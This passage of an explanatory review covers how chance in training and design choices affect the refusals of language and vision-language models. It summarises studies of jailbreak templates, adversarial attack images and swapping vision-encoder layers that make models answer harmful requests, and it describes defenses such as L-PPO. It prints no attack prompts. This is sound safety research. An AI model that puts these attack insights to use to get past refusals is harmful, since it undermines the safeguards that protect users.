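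Each of these 75 models went through the same safety training twice, with only the order of the examples changed, which produced 150 models. The training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on a public mixture that includes refusals, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses without a separate reward model.

Every model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Of these prompts, 1,212 combined one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates, which are reusable jailbreak texts written by people. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that WildGuard, a model that labels refusals, did not label as refusals. The model's profile is the list of these rates for all prompts.

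Chang and colleagues measured the similarity of two profiles by their correlation, which is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate. A model that refuses a prompt half the time will often refuse 8 or 12 times out of 20. This noise lowers the correlation between any two profiles, even two measurements of the same model.

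To remove it, they split each model's responses into odd- and even-numbered halves and correlated the two halves. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the full set of 20 is

ρ = 2*h* / (1 + *h*),

and the corrected correlation between models *a* and *b* is

*r*(corrected) = *r*(observed) / √(ρₐ ρ_b).

In a first batch of twelve models, pairs from the same pretraining run had an observed correlation of 0.930, and the models' reliabilities were around 0.945. Dividing the correlation by the reliability corrects for sampling noise and gives 0.984, so noise accounts for most of the gap between 0.930 and 1. Pairs from different runs had an observed correlation of 0.767, which the same correction raises only to about 0.81, so a real difference between the runs remains.

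### Which jailbreaks work

The table gives the averages for the full set of models. "Reliably answered" means a model answered the prompt at least nine times in ten. The last column compares two attack templates whose success rates on the first model differ by 10 to 20 points, and gives the share of cases in which the template that was less successful on the first model is more successful on the second.

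| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts one reliably answers that the other does too | Template order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. The results contradicted Chang and colleagues' preregistered prediction that the data would matter at least as much as the seed.

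In 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, the same attack template, out of 91, was the most successful on both models. This was true of only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. If a red team (people hired to attack a model before release) ranks attacks by their success on one model, that ranking may therefore not hold for the next model trained with the same recipe.

The runs differ less than the paper's title could suggest. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on another run of the same recipe, so strong jailbreaks mostly transfer between runs. The runs differ more in how they respond to particular combinations of template and request. When they subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the gap in correlation between pairs of models that shared a run and pairs that shared only data grew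 from 0.210 to 0.525 on those prompts.

These combinations are distinctive enough to identify a model. Given one model's profile, Chang and colleagues always picked out the other model from the same pretraining run among all 75 runs. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time. The same method identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 attempts.

Chang and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Earlier research had identified a refusal direction inside language models, which is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. For each prompt, they replaced one model's position along this direction with that of a model from another run, and the first model's profile moved about halfway toward the second's.

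For comparing designs, 0.811 is a more useful reference point than 1. If two architectures, each pretrained once, had profiles that correlated at 0.80, that would not show that the architecture changes which attacks succeed, because a second run of the first architecture might have correlated no better with the original.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier hint that pretraining seeds leave lasting differences. The team trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But on two of the tasks, when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues called reward models underspecified, borrowing the term from their co-author D'Amour.

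### The same seed gives a different model

Giving both designs the same seed may not remove this variation. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed. In short test runs, the weights differed after the first training step. By the end of pretraining, the reruns were about 94% as far from the original as a model with a different seed.

After safety training, models from these three runs had an average corrected correlation of 0.844. For the same recipe, the figure was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same run. Sharing a seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. Chang and colleagues also trained one model that shared only the original's starting weights and another that shared only its data order, but they detected no increase in correlation from either.

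Runs of two different designs are thus close to independent even when they share a seed, so comparing the designs still requires several runs of each.

### How often a model answers

Correlation doesn't measure differences in overall level. If one model answers every prompt 10 percentage points more often than another, their profiles still correlate perfectly. The results above therefore describe which prompts break a model, not how many do.

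The data recipe had a large influence on how often a model answered, but little on which prompts it answered. It accounted for 49% of the variance between models in average non-refusal rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed. These shares are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the pretraining run, so the study doesn't establish that data outweighs chance.

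Attack success rates are averages of this kind, so the size of the chance component matters to anyone who compares them. The standard deviation was 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between safety-training seeds. Together they give a single model's average a standard error of

√(2.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.4 points

as an estimate of what its recipe typically produces. The unrounded figure is 3.44. Three pretraining runs bring it down to 3.44/√3 = 1.99. Collecting more responses would have made almost no difference, because each average already rested on about 64,000 responses and random word choice contributed at most 0.2 points.

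The recipes themselves differed by about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model of each, they got the opposite ranking from the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

The builder with two projectors can use these figures as a rough guide. The difference between two single models has a standard error √2 times that of one model, or 4.9 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, two models of the same design will differ by 4 points or more about 41% of the time. Averaging three pretraining runs of each design reduces that to about 16%. If both projectors are attached to the same pretrained language model, only the 2.1 points of variation from later training apply, and the chance of a gap that large is about 18% with one model of each design. Projector training may vary more or less than the safety training that Chang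 and colleagues repeated.

Measuring over-refusal takes even more runs. Refusal rates on harmless prompts varied across pretraining runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and a single model's average had a standard error of 4.51 points. Reducing that error to below 2 points would take six pretraining runs. In a side experiment on another model of the same size, OLMo 2 1B, Chang and colleagues changed only the seed of the DPO stage. Across three seeds, the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound harmful ranged from 29.7% to 37.3%. When they repeated the DPO stage from the same fine-tuned model with the same seed, the rate moved by only 0.6 points.

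### How far the 150 models can be trusted

The weakest part of the study is its judge, WildGuard, which identified nearly all the real answers but also misclassified many refusals as answers. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 0.528. After two of the authors labeled a sample of responses by hand, they corrected the rate to 0.278, with a 95% interval of 0.230 to 0.324.

The judge, WildGuard, may have created the main result. Models from the same pretraining run write very similar responses, so WildGuard may make the same mistakes on both, which would inflate their correlation. The authors therefore labeled 1,200 responses from four models themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. With their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for pairs from the same run than for pairs from different runs. With WildGuard's labels on the same responses, the difference was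 0.203. The interval around 0.156 is wide (0.036 to 0.294) but excludes zero. WildGuard may have inflated the difference, but it doesn't seem to have created it.

It is less clear how the judge's errors affect the standard error of 3.44 points. The paper corrected rates by multiplying them by the share of WildGuard's "not a refusal" labels that people confirmed, roughly half. The same correction would shrink the standard error to about 1.8 points. But if WildGuard has the same true and false positive rates on every model, its errors compress real differences between models, and the hand labels imply that the true standard error is nearer 5.7 points. The published figure is best read as a measure of how much the rates assigned by WildGuard vary.

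Another limit is that all 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples. When Chang and colleagues retrained three of the pretrained models with different public safety data, pairs of models from the same pretraining run again correlated more strongly than pairs from different runs, by 0.178. But two models from the same pretraining run had a corrected correlation of only 0.558 if their safety data differed, far below the 0.811 for separate runs with the same safety data. The pretraining run therefore has the larger effect only while the safety data stay fixed, and a builder who changes a design and its safety data together cannot tell which one changed the profile.

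The models are also small and come from one family. The gap between pairs that shared a run and pairs that shared only data was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Those figures are too few and too irregular to extrapolate to the models that companies deploy. Larger tests will take a lot of processor time. Pretraining one 1-billion-parameter model took about 745 hours of it on Nvidia's H200 chips, roughly 25 times as much as the safety training for one model.

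### Chance after pretraining

Many developers fine-tune a released model instead of pretraining their own, and chance affects fine-tuning too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets with the safety questions removed. They repeated each run with five seeds and tested the resulting models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests.

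The largest gap between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found was for Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset, when the model fulfilled 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another. Typical gaps were smaller. Part of the 9-point gap is chance, since five equally safe models that each answered the 440 requests once could easily spread over 4 or 5 points. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, regardless of seed. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, had a smaller and less reliable effect. It increased Llama's average harmfulness, but a researcher with only one seed might have concluded otherwise.

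Differences from pretraining can also stay hidden until later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took one partly trained OLMo-2-1B model and continued training it in six ways that differed only in the last 500 million tokens, about 1% of the total. One version finished on ordinary web text and another on safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them). All six then received identical instruction tuning. Afterward, the web and safety versions scored within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following, and the safety version never scored higher.

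Both versions then went through the same DPO training on helpfulness data. The web version's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety version's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers produced the same pattern. Both versions learned the task equally well, but the web version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety version's by 6.1.

This difference was systematic, since it depended on the content of the last tokens. When Lu and colleagues trained two versions on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, the version trained on the safety text last kept more of its refusals on all three benchmarks. They used three seeds only for the stages after the final tokens, so each version had just one training run on those tokens. Still, the order experiment and a similar result with another model, Pythia-1B, make it unlikely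 that chance explains the whole effect.

Safety text may matter little for models with long pretraining. Its advantage fell from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 4 trillion others. The version trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse and hadn't become better at recognizing harm. In a test of an architectural default, two designs that refuse alike after instruction tuning therefore need another test after the last training stage.

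### Chance in a single response

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, held each model fixed and varied only the sampling. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests under 20 settings (four temperatures with five seeds each). A judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 responses.

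For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the temperature from zero to 1 increased the share of requests that changed label between seeds from 5.1% to 23.6%. The model always picks the most probable token at temperature zero, so the changes there come from rounding on the graphics processor and from the judge, which sometimes labeled the same text differently. Over all 20 settings, 27% of requests to Llama changed label under one judge and 32% under another.

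Most of these requests are borderline. Llama's least stable category was copyright, where 89% of requests fell below Larsen's stability threshold, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. A single Llama response matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time.

Much of the noise from sampling cancels out in an average over hundreds of prompts, but it is a bigger problem in tests that compare responses to two versions of the same request. If a model refuses a typed request once and then answers the same request as a picture, the format may have made the difference, or the model may have given its less common response. Sampling each version repeatedly can settle which explanation is right, but it can't show whether another training run would respond the same way.

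### Attack images that work on one model

Attackers can also optimize images to jailbreak a particular vision-language model. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such images work on other models, using more than 40 models with public weights. The images always succeeded against the model they were optimized for but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model.

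This difference is much larger than the one Chang and colleagues found for text, where the best jailbreaks from one run remained mostly effective on another. But the two kinds of attack are hardly comparable, because people wrote the text templates for general use, while each image was fitted to the exact weights of one model or a small group. An image also has far more adjustable values than a short text, which Schaeffer and colleagues suggest may allow a solution so specific that it fails on other models.

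Adversarial images transferred only partially, and only between closely related models. Four models started from the same vision encoder, language model and projector weights, and three of them received extra training data. An image made for the first model raised a judge's score for harmful, useful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training.

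In two-stage training, the builder trains the projector alone and then trains it together with the language model. One-stage training skips the first step, and the resulting models perform equally well on ordinary benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer from a one-stage model to its two-stage counterpart, although both had started from identical weights. They point out that the extra stage effectively gives the projector a different starting point, and they infer that how image features enter the language model plays a critical part in transfer.

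If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a new random seed for the projector might be enough to stop an attack image from working. A failed transfer between two designs would then be weak evidence that they differ in any important way, and even weaker evidence that the second is safer, since a fresh attack succeeded against every model the researchers tried. They do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and they achieved strong transfer to models for which they had several near-copies. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate attack on each design, with equal effort, and on more than one trained model per design.

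## The choice of vision-encoder layer

Bachu and colleagues measured how a model's answers to harmful requests change with the encoder layer, but they changed the layer only in models that were already trained. Other researchers have retrained models on different layers but tested only their capabilities. The case for treating the layer as a safety-relevant default depends on how far these two kinds of evidence can be combined.

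### What the layers represent

CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, builds up its description of an image gradually. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, write the step from one layer's grid of vectors to the next as

*H*(*i*) = FFN( MSA( *H*(*i* − 1) ) ) + *H*(*i* − 1).

Multi-head self-attention (MSA) lets each patch draw information from the others, and a small feed-forward network (FFN) then transforms each patch's vector separately. The layer adds the result to its input grid, so the output has the same shape. A projector trained on one layer's features will therefore accept features from any other layer without raising an error.

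The addition also makes neighboring layers similar. Chen and colleagues compared layers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They sorted CLIP's 24 layers into a shallow group (1 to 12), a middle group (13 to 20) and a deep group (21 to 24).

Early layers mostly capture edges, textures and simple shapes. *SPIDER* (2026), a method for discarding surplus image vectors, maps the patches that receive the most attention. These patches are spread evenly in layers 1 to 6, begin to cluster at layer 12, and by layer 24 form clusters that correspond to major objects or parts of the scene. The ability to read text also develops across the layers. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model on each layer, the score on OCRBench, a text-reading benchmark, was 32 with layer 11, 70 with layer 12 and 233 with layer 23.

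The last layer scored only 197. CLIP learns by matching captions with a single summary vector from its last layer, so the patch vectors there receive little direct training. Chen and colleagues argue that this training suppresses local detail, most of all in the last layer.

### How the second-to-last layer became the default

Liu and colleagues compared layer 23 only with layer 24, and layer 23 scored 0.96 percentage points higher on ScienceQA. They tested this on a 13-billion-parameter model trained for ScienceQA, which was separate from the LLaVA chatbot. ScienceQA is also a weak test of image features, because GPT-4 answered 82.69% of the questions correctly without the images.

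The margin is small by statistical standards too. With 4,241 questions, it would be significant at the 5% level in a paired test only if fewer than about 10% of the questions were answered correctly by just one of the two models. Liu and colleagues did not report how many were. The calculation also ignores variation between training runs.

Later work supports the choice in terms of capability. *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares five versions of LLaVA trained on layers 6, 12, 18, 23 and 24. Layer 23 was best overall, but layer 24 was best on knowledge questions, layer 12 on fine-grained perception, and layer 18 on charts, text and avoiding invented objects. Layer 6 was not best in any category. Chen and colleagues also recommend layer 23 among the deep layers but disagree about text, finding deep layers essential for it.

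Other developers use different defaults. Some versions of InternVL, another family of open models, use the last encoder layer, and others use the fourth-to-last. Chen and colleagues say that developers rarely base such choices on rigorous analysis.

### Near-ties among retrained models

Chen and colleagues compared all 24 layers by connecting CLIP to a small, 1.4-billion-parameter language model and training it on the LLaVA-1.5 data, once for each layer. The table gives their results for the last eight layers, as percentages. SEED-Bench and MMBench are broad multiple-choice tests, GQA tests visual reasoning, and POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that are absent.

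| Layer used in training | GQA | SEED-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 53.86 | 32.81 | 84.46 | 0.26 |
| 18 | 54.37 | 52.06 | 84.26 | 29.38 |
| 19 | 48.32 | 44.64 | 81.47 | 20.02 |
| 20 | 54.83 | 51.72 | 84.76 | 26.03 |
| 21 | 49.47 | 35.42 | 81.91 | 0.95 |
| 22 | 54.52 | 49.60 | 84.79 | 23.28 |
| 23 | 54.61 | 52.84 | 84.00 | 35.31 |
| 24 | 53.61 | 51.09 | 83.65 | 32.65 |

Layers 18 and 23 differ by less than a point on GQA, SEED-Bench and POPE, but by almost 6 points on MMBench. A builder who relied on the first three benchmarks could reasonably call the two designs equivalent within a one-point margin, if the tests had enough questions, but adding MMBench would reverse that conclusion. When Chen and colleagues increased the instruction data from 665,000 to a million examples, the gap fell below 0.2 points on GQA and POPE but grew to 10.5 on MMBench.

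Some of the differences in the table probably come from chance in training. Layers 19 and 21 score below both of their neighbors on all four benchmarks, which is odd if adjacent layers hold similar features. A bad training run would explain each dip at least as well as a flaw in the layer would. The order of the last two layers is also unstable. On CVBench, a test of spatial relations and depth, layer 24 led layer 23 by 2.4 points with the original data and trailed it by 4.5 points with a somewhat larger dataset.

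None of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks tests refusal. The most direct test of this default would be to give several models trained on layer 18 and several trained on layer 23 the same safety training, then compare their responses to the same harmful requests.

### Changing the layer in a finished model

To test refusal, Bachu and colleagues paired harmful typed requests with harmless, irrelevant images, such as a city skyline. They fed the language model image features from one encoder layer after another, keeping the typed request the same each time. They used another model, Llama Guard, to label the responses as safe or unsafe.

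For LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate on the researchers' own test set averaged 75.4% with early layers (1 to 8), 70.0% with middle layers (9 to 16) and 48.5% with late layers (17 to 24). The decline from early to late layers was smaller on the other two test sets. The first set has 100 prompts, but they combine only ten harmful requests with ten images.

The early and middle settings score much lower than the late one on ordinary benchmarks. On VQA-v2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, accuracy was 24.8% with early layers, 47.3% with middle layers and 74.1% with late layers. A builder comparing these settings would have rejected the first two on accuracy alone, so their higher attack success rates are not an example of a safety difference that ordinary benchmarks miss.

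Retraining seems to remove much of this loss. With the same early, middle and late layers, Chen and colleagues' retrained models averaged 42.8%, 50.5% and 52.9% respectively on GQA. The middle-layer score was 95% of the late-layer score, compared with 64% for Bachu and colleagues' altered model on VQA-v2. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks and language models differ, but it suggests that middle layers contain most of the information such questions require, and that a projector trained on layer 23 can't pass it on.

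Layers 17 to 24 come closest to equivalence, but Bachu and colleagues give attack success for individual layers only as plotted curves. In one printed example, LLaVA-1.5 refused a request in its normal setting but answered it when given features from layer 22. A single response is little evidence of how often such a small change matters. The group averages don't show this either, because the average for the late layers combines the default layer with layers the model never trained on.

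In *Unfair Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the study, the effect on Llama 3.2 Vision was mostly confined to early layers. Attack success averaged 13.7% for layers 1 to 10, 0.4% for layers 11 to 20 and 1.3% for layers 21 to 32. The early average is high largely because one layer reached 58%; the other nine averaged about 9%.

Bachu and colleagues suggest that the change affected Llama 3.2 less because its safety training included images, whereas only the language model in LLaVA-1.5 had any safety training. That may be right, but the two models also differ in their encoders, their language models, and how they pass image features to the language model.

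### The judges disagree about which layers are worst

Bachu and colleagues evaluated LLaVA-1.5 with several measures, including Llama Guard. The table gives the results before any additional safety training. The first four rows come from their own test set.

| Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Llama Guard | 75.4% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Attack success, human raters | 29.5% | 55.1% | 66.0% |
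| Reward model's score (higher is better) | 0.57 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 8.2 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 8.4% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy on VQA-v2 | 24.8% | 47.3% | 74.1% |

The human raters reversed Llama Guard's ranking. Three volunteers labeled responses without knowing which setting had produced them, and they agreed closely. On a second test set, which paired harmful requests with COCO photographs, the attack success rates based on their labels were 39.7%, 83.3% and 64.4%. The early layers had the lowest rate on both sets.

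Each volunteer labeled 200 responses, covering two test sets, three groups of layers, and models before and after further training. If the responses were spread evenly, each figure is based on about 17 and has a standard error of roughly 12 points. The ratings are therefore too imprecise to rank middle layers against late ones, but the 36-point gap between early and late layers on the first set is harder to attribute to chance.

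Llama Guard's false positives are a likely cause of the conflict. Bachu and colleagues report that early layers sometimes led to incomplete or incoherent text, and that Llama Guard once labeled a single Cyrillic letter unsafe. A person would not count gibberish as a successful attack, so Llama Guard may have had a higher false positive rate on responses generated from early layers.

The toxicity scores can't resolve the disagreement because they come from Perspective, an automatic tool that reacts to harmful words even inside a refusal. It scored "I'm sorry" at 1.7 and a longer refusal that repeated the harmful request at 42. The reward model's scores, like the human ratings, are worst for late layers, but Bachu and colleagues note that the model was trained on well-formed responses and may be unreliable on incoherent ones.

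### Why attack success rose between the two versions

For LLaVA-1.5, *Unfair Alignment* reports attack success rates of 50.0%, 46.6% and 21.4% for early, middle and late layers. The version published in 2025 reports 75.4%, 70.0% and 48.5%, which are 23 to 27 points higher, but its toxicity scores are the same to within a hundredth of a point. Because toxicity depends only on the text of the responses, Bachu and colleagues almost certainly judged the same responses in both versions.

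The different definitions of attack success don't explain the increase. The 2024 version averages each layer's share of harmful responses. The 2025 version averages over layers and prompts together, which gives the same number when every layer receives the same prompts.

Counting different layers as late wouldn't be enough either. The 2024 figure for late layers, 21.428%, equals 150 divided by 7, so it may be an average over seven layers, each tested on 100 prompts. If so, adding an eighth layer on which every attack succeeded would raise it only to about 31%.

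The judge is the remaining possible confound. *Unfair Alignment* plots results from two later versions of Llama Guard beside its main results, and changing the version or the judge's instructions could change the labels of a quarter of the responses. The gap between early and late layers hardly changed, at 28.6 points with the 2024 version and 26.9 with the 2025 version. But the share of harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5 answered when using late-layer features was 21% according to one version and 49% according to the other.

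### Unfamiliar features or damaged ones

Bachu and colleagues attribute the harmful answers to out-of-distribution features, which are unlike any in the model's training. Combined with a harmful request, these features put the language model in an internal state that its safety training didn't cover. The model then continues the text as it would have before that training.

A simpler explanation is that features from the wrong layer may act as garbled input, making the language model worse at everything, including refusing. The collapse in VQA-v2 accuracy fits this explanation. So do the human ratings on the second test set, where attack success was highest with middle layers, because moderate damage could disrupt refusals while leaving the text fluent enough to be harmful, whereas severe damage could make the text useless.

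A control with matched noise could distinguish between the two explanations. A tester would add random noise to the default layer's features until they were as far from the originals as, for example, layer 12's features are. If attack success rose as much as it does with layer 12, that layer's particular content would be irrelevant, but if the model kept refusing, something specific to layer 12 would be responsible. A second version would add noise until VQA-v2 accuracy fell to the same level as with layer 12, since features equally far from the originals may not impair the model equally. Human raters would have to judge the responses in both versions because Llama Guard has trouble with incoherent text.

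*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences* (2026) shows why such a control is useful. It examines a method for restoring refusals when an image is present by shifting the model's internal state in a chosen direction. An independent judge found that refusals rose in 14 of 15 test conditions. Random shifts of the same size had an average effect of −0.004, practically zero, so the increase depended on the direction of the shift.

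Some evidence suggests that encoder layers differ in more than how much damage they cause. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that changes in early and later vision layers affected refusal in Qwen3-VL-4B differently. However, that study, like the proposed noise control, concerns only finished models.

### Safety training for other layers

As a remedy, Bachu and colleagues propose safety training on the features the model will receive. Their method, layer-wise PPO (L-PPO), is reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that the image features come from a chosen encoder layer instead of the default. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. To save computation, they trained only small matrices added to the language model.

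The researchers compared L-PPO with supervised fine-tuning, training on RedTeam2K in both cases. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5 on their own test set, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Layers | Before | After L-PPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 75.4% | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Middle | 70.0% | 47.5% | 69.0% |
| Late | 48.5% | 21.3% | 45.2% |
| Average | 64.6% | 38.0% | 55.1% |

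Human raters saw a larger improvement, from an average of 50.2% to 16.7%. The benefit of L-PPO therefore doesn't depend on which judge is right, although the ranking of the layers does. L-PPO also didn't make the model refuse harmless questions more often. The average refusal rate went from 4.7% to 4.0% on 150 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, each paired with a COCO photograph. In the VQA-v2 examples that Bachu and colleagues print, answers before and after training are similar in quality.

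The result suggests that a language model can learn to refuse when it receives features from an unusual layer, even through a projector trained for a different layer. This supports the idea that gaps in safety training contributed to the original failures. But part of the improvement may come from extra safety training of any kind, which LLaVA-1.5 badly needed. Training a model with the same amount of PPO on default-layer features, then testing it on all the other layers, would show how much the choice of training layer adds.

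Some of the improvement may also come from test prompts that appeared in training. RedTeam2K draws partly on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and Bachu and colleagues took the prompts for both human-rated test sets from the same collection.

L-PPO works on one layer at a time, and Bachu and colleagues leave training for all layers at once to future work. They worry that a single model trained on every layer might refuse less reliably on each and lose some general ability. An operator who knows which layer a product will use needs only one round of training. L-PPO is less practical for a model that might stop at different layers for different images.

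Such models are a realistic prospect because running fewer encoder layers saves time and memory. *t-gems* (Presta, Stefanski and colleagues, 2026) proposes modules that use the accompanying text to decide when CLIP's image encoder can stop early. The modules are designed for comparing images with text, but a similar shortcut in a vision-language model would produce the kind of mismatch that Bachu and colleagues studied.

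### Designs that combine layers

Many builders now combine features from several layers instead of choosing one. *MMFuser* (2024), an early example, adds detail from shallow and intermediate layers to the usual last-layer features. Builders must still choose which layers to combine, and *Multi-Layer Visual Feature Fusion in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) observes that they often do so arbitrarily. It reports the best results when the layers come from different stages of the encoder, with stages defined by how similar the layers' features are.

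Chen and colleagues tried the simplest method, joining the vectors end to end. With layers 3, 18 and 23, each patch has 3,072 numbers instead of 1,024, and a single linear layer converts them for the language model. Compared with using layer 23 alone, this raised the MMBench score from 35.3% to 49.2% and the SEED-Bench score from 52.8% to 57.2%. They also report a gain of 4.5 points on GQA, but the baseline they use is 52.84%, which is the SEED-Bench score. Their main results give a GQA baseline of 54.61%, so the real gain is probably about 2.7 points.

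Another approach passes features from different encoder layers into different parts of the language model. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lets the language model draw on the encoder's whole hierarchy of layers as needed. On document-reading benchmarks, this method improved a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.9% in total. In the same tests, DeepStack, an older design that adds image features at several depths of the language model, often did worse than an ordinary projector.

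Qwen3-VL, a widely used family of open models, uses a version of the DeepStack arrangement. The language model takes its input from the last encoder layer and adds extra features from three intermediate encoder layers after each of its own first three layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested which features determine the answer by giving the two routes different versions of one photograph, one with a red object and the other with the same object in blue.

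The two largest dense Qwen models in the main tests, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, took an object's color from the input route. Recoloring the object there changed 65–74% of answers about its color, while recoloring it only in the intermediate features changed none. The original DeepStack model showed the opposite pattern. Recoloring the object in the input changed 5% of its answers, and recoloring it in the later features changed 63%. Those later features come from higher-resolution crops at the same encoder layer, so the contrast between the models doesn't reflect encoder depth alone.

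Intermediate features can influence a model's answers in ways that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal. In a test with striped shapes, conflicting intermediate features changed 20% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers when the input image was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Without the conflict, the model answered every question correctly in both cases. Du and colleagues conclude that neither a model's architecture nor its accuracy on matching images shows what each route does.

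The same is likely to hold for refusals, which Du and colleagues did not test. Qwen3-VL is safety-trained with all four sets of features present, so it may not refuse reliably with fewer. Yet an operator has good reason to remove some, because Du and colleagues found that sending only the main features of the original DeepStack model between machines cut the data by 49%, with accuracy comparable to compressing and sending everything. An operator who removes features after checking only accuracy has changed what the model's refusals depend on, and should repeat the refusal tests on the reduced model.

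## The choice of projector

The encoder's features reach the language model only through the projector, whichever layer they come from. Some projectors convert each feature vector separately, while others condense the whole grid of vectors into a short list.

### Converting every patch or condensing the image

The two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5 is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with a simple nonlinear function φ between its two matrices:

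*x* = *W*₂ φ(*W*₁ *f*).

In the 7-billion-parameter version, *f* is the 1,024 numbers that describe one patch, and *x* is the 4,096 numbers that the language model receives for that patch. The network applies the same two matrices to each of the 576 patches separately. The language model therefore receives 576 image vectors, called visual tokens, and its own layers must pick out the relevant ones.

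The main alternative is the Q-Former, or querying transformer, which Li, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *BLIP-2*. It returns 32 vectors whatever the size of the image. It starts from 32 query vectors, which it learns in training and then reuses for every image. The queries first exchange information with one another. Each query *i* then scores every patch *j* and takes a weighted average of what the patches contain:

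*aᵢⱼ* = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σₗ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₗ* / √*d*),  *zᵢ* = Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*.

Here *kⱼ* and *vⱼ* are learned transformations of the patch's features, *d* is the length of the vectors being compared, and each query's weights sum to one. The Q-Former repeats this step in every other layer, and a final matrix converts the results to the language model's input size. With the CLIP encoder, the Q-Former reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers.

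Li and colleagues trained the Q-Former on 129 million captioned images, first to relate images to their captions and then to give a language model the information it needed to write the captions. They made its output narrow to force the queries to keep the information most relevant to the text. As a result, details that captions seldom mention may never reach the language model. If the missing detail is what makes a request dangerous, the model has no basis for refusing.

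### Why builders choose each design

The Q-Former saves computation, because a language model processes 32 extra vectors much faster than 576. Li and colleagues also kept the encoder and the language model frozen, so they trained only 188 million parameters. Training their largest model took less than nine days on one machine with 16 GPUs. Freezing was also meant to keep the language model from losing old abilities during training on images.

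The MLP is simpler and needs less data. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 558,000 captioned images before instruction tuning, and training all of LLaVA-1.5 took about a day on eight processors. They borrowed the two-layer design from research on self-supervised image models, where it had worked better than a single matrix.

The best evidence on capability comes from *To Preserve or To Compress* (2024), in which Lin, Chen and colleagues retrained a LLaVA-style model with different projectors but the same encoder, data and language model. Besides the MLP and the Q-Former, they tried averaging neighboring patches and the C-Abstractor, which condenses the grid with convolutions (learned combinations of nearby patches). The table gives their scores for 336-pixel images.

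| Projector | Image vectors | VQA-v2 | GQA | TextVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 576 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 56.4 | 71.0 |
| Averaging, then MLP | 144 | 76.4 | 60.1 | 53.9 | 70.2 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 76.8 | 61.1 | 54.4 | 71.4 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 67.2 | 53.3 | 46.9 | 70.9 |

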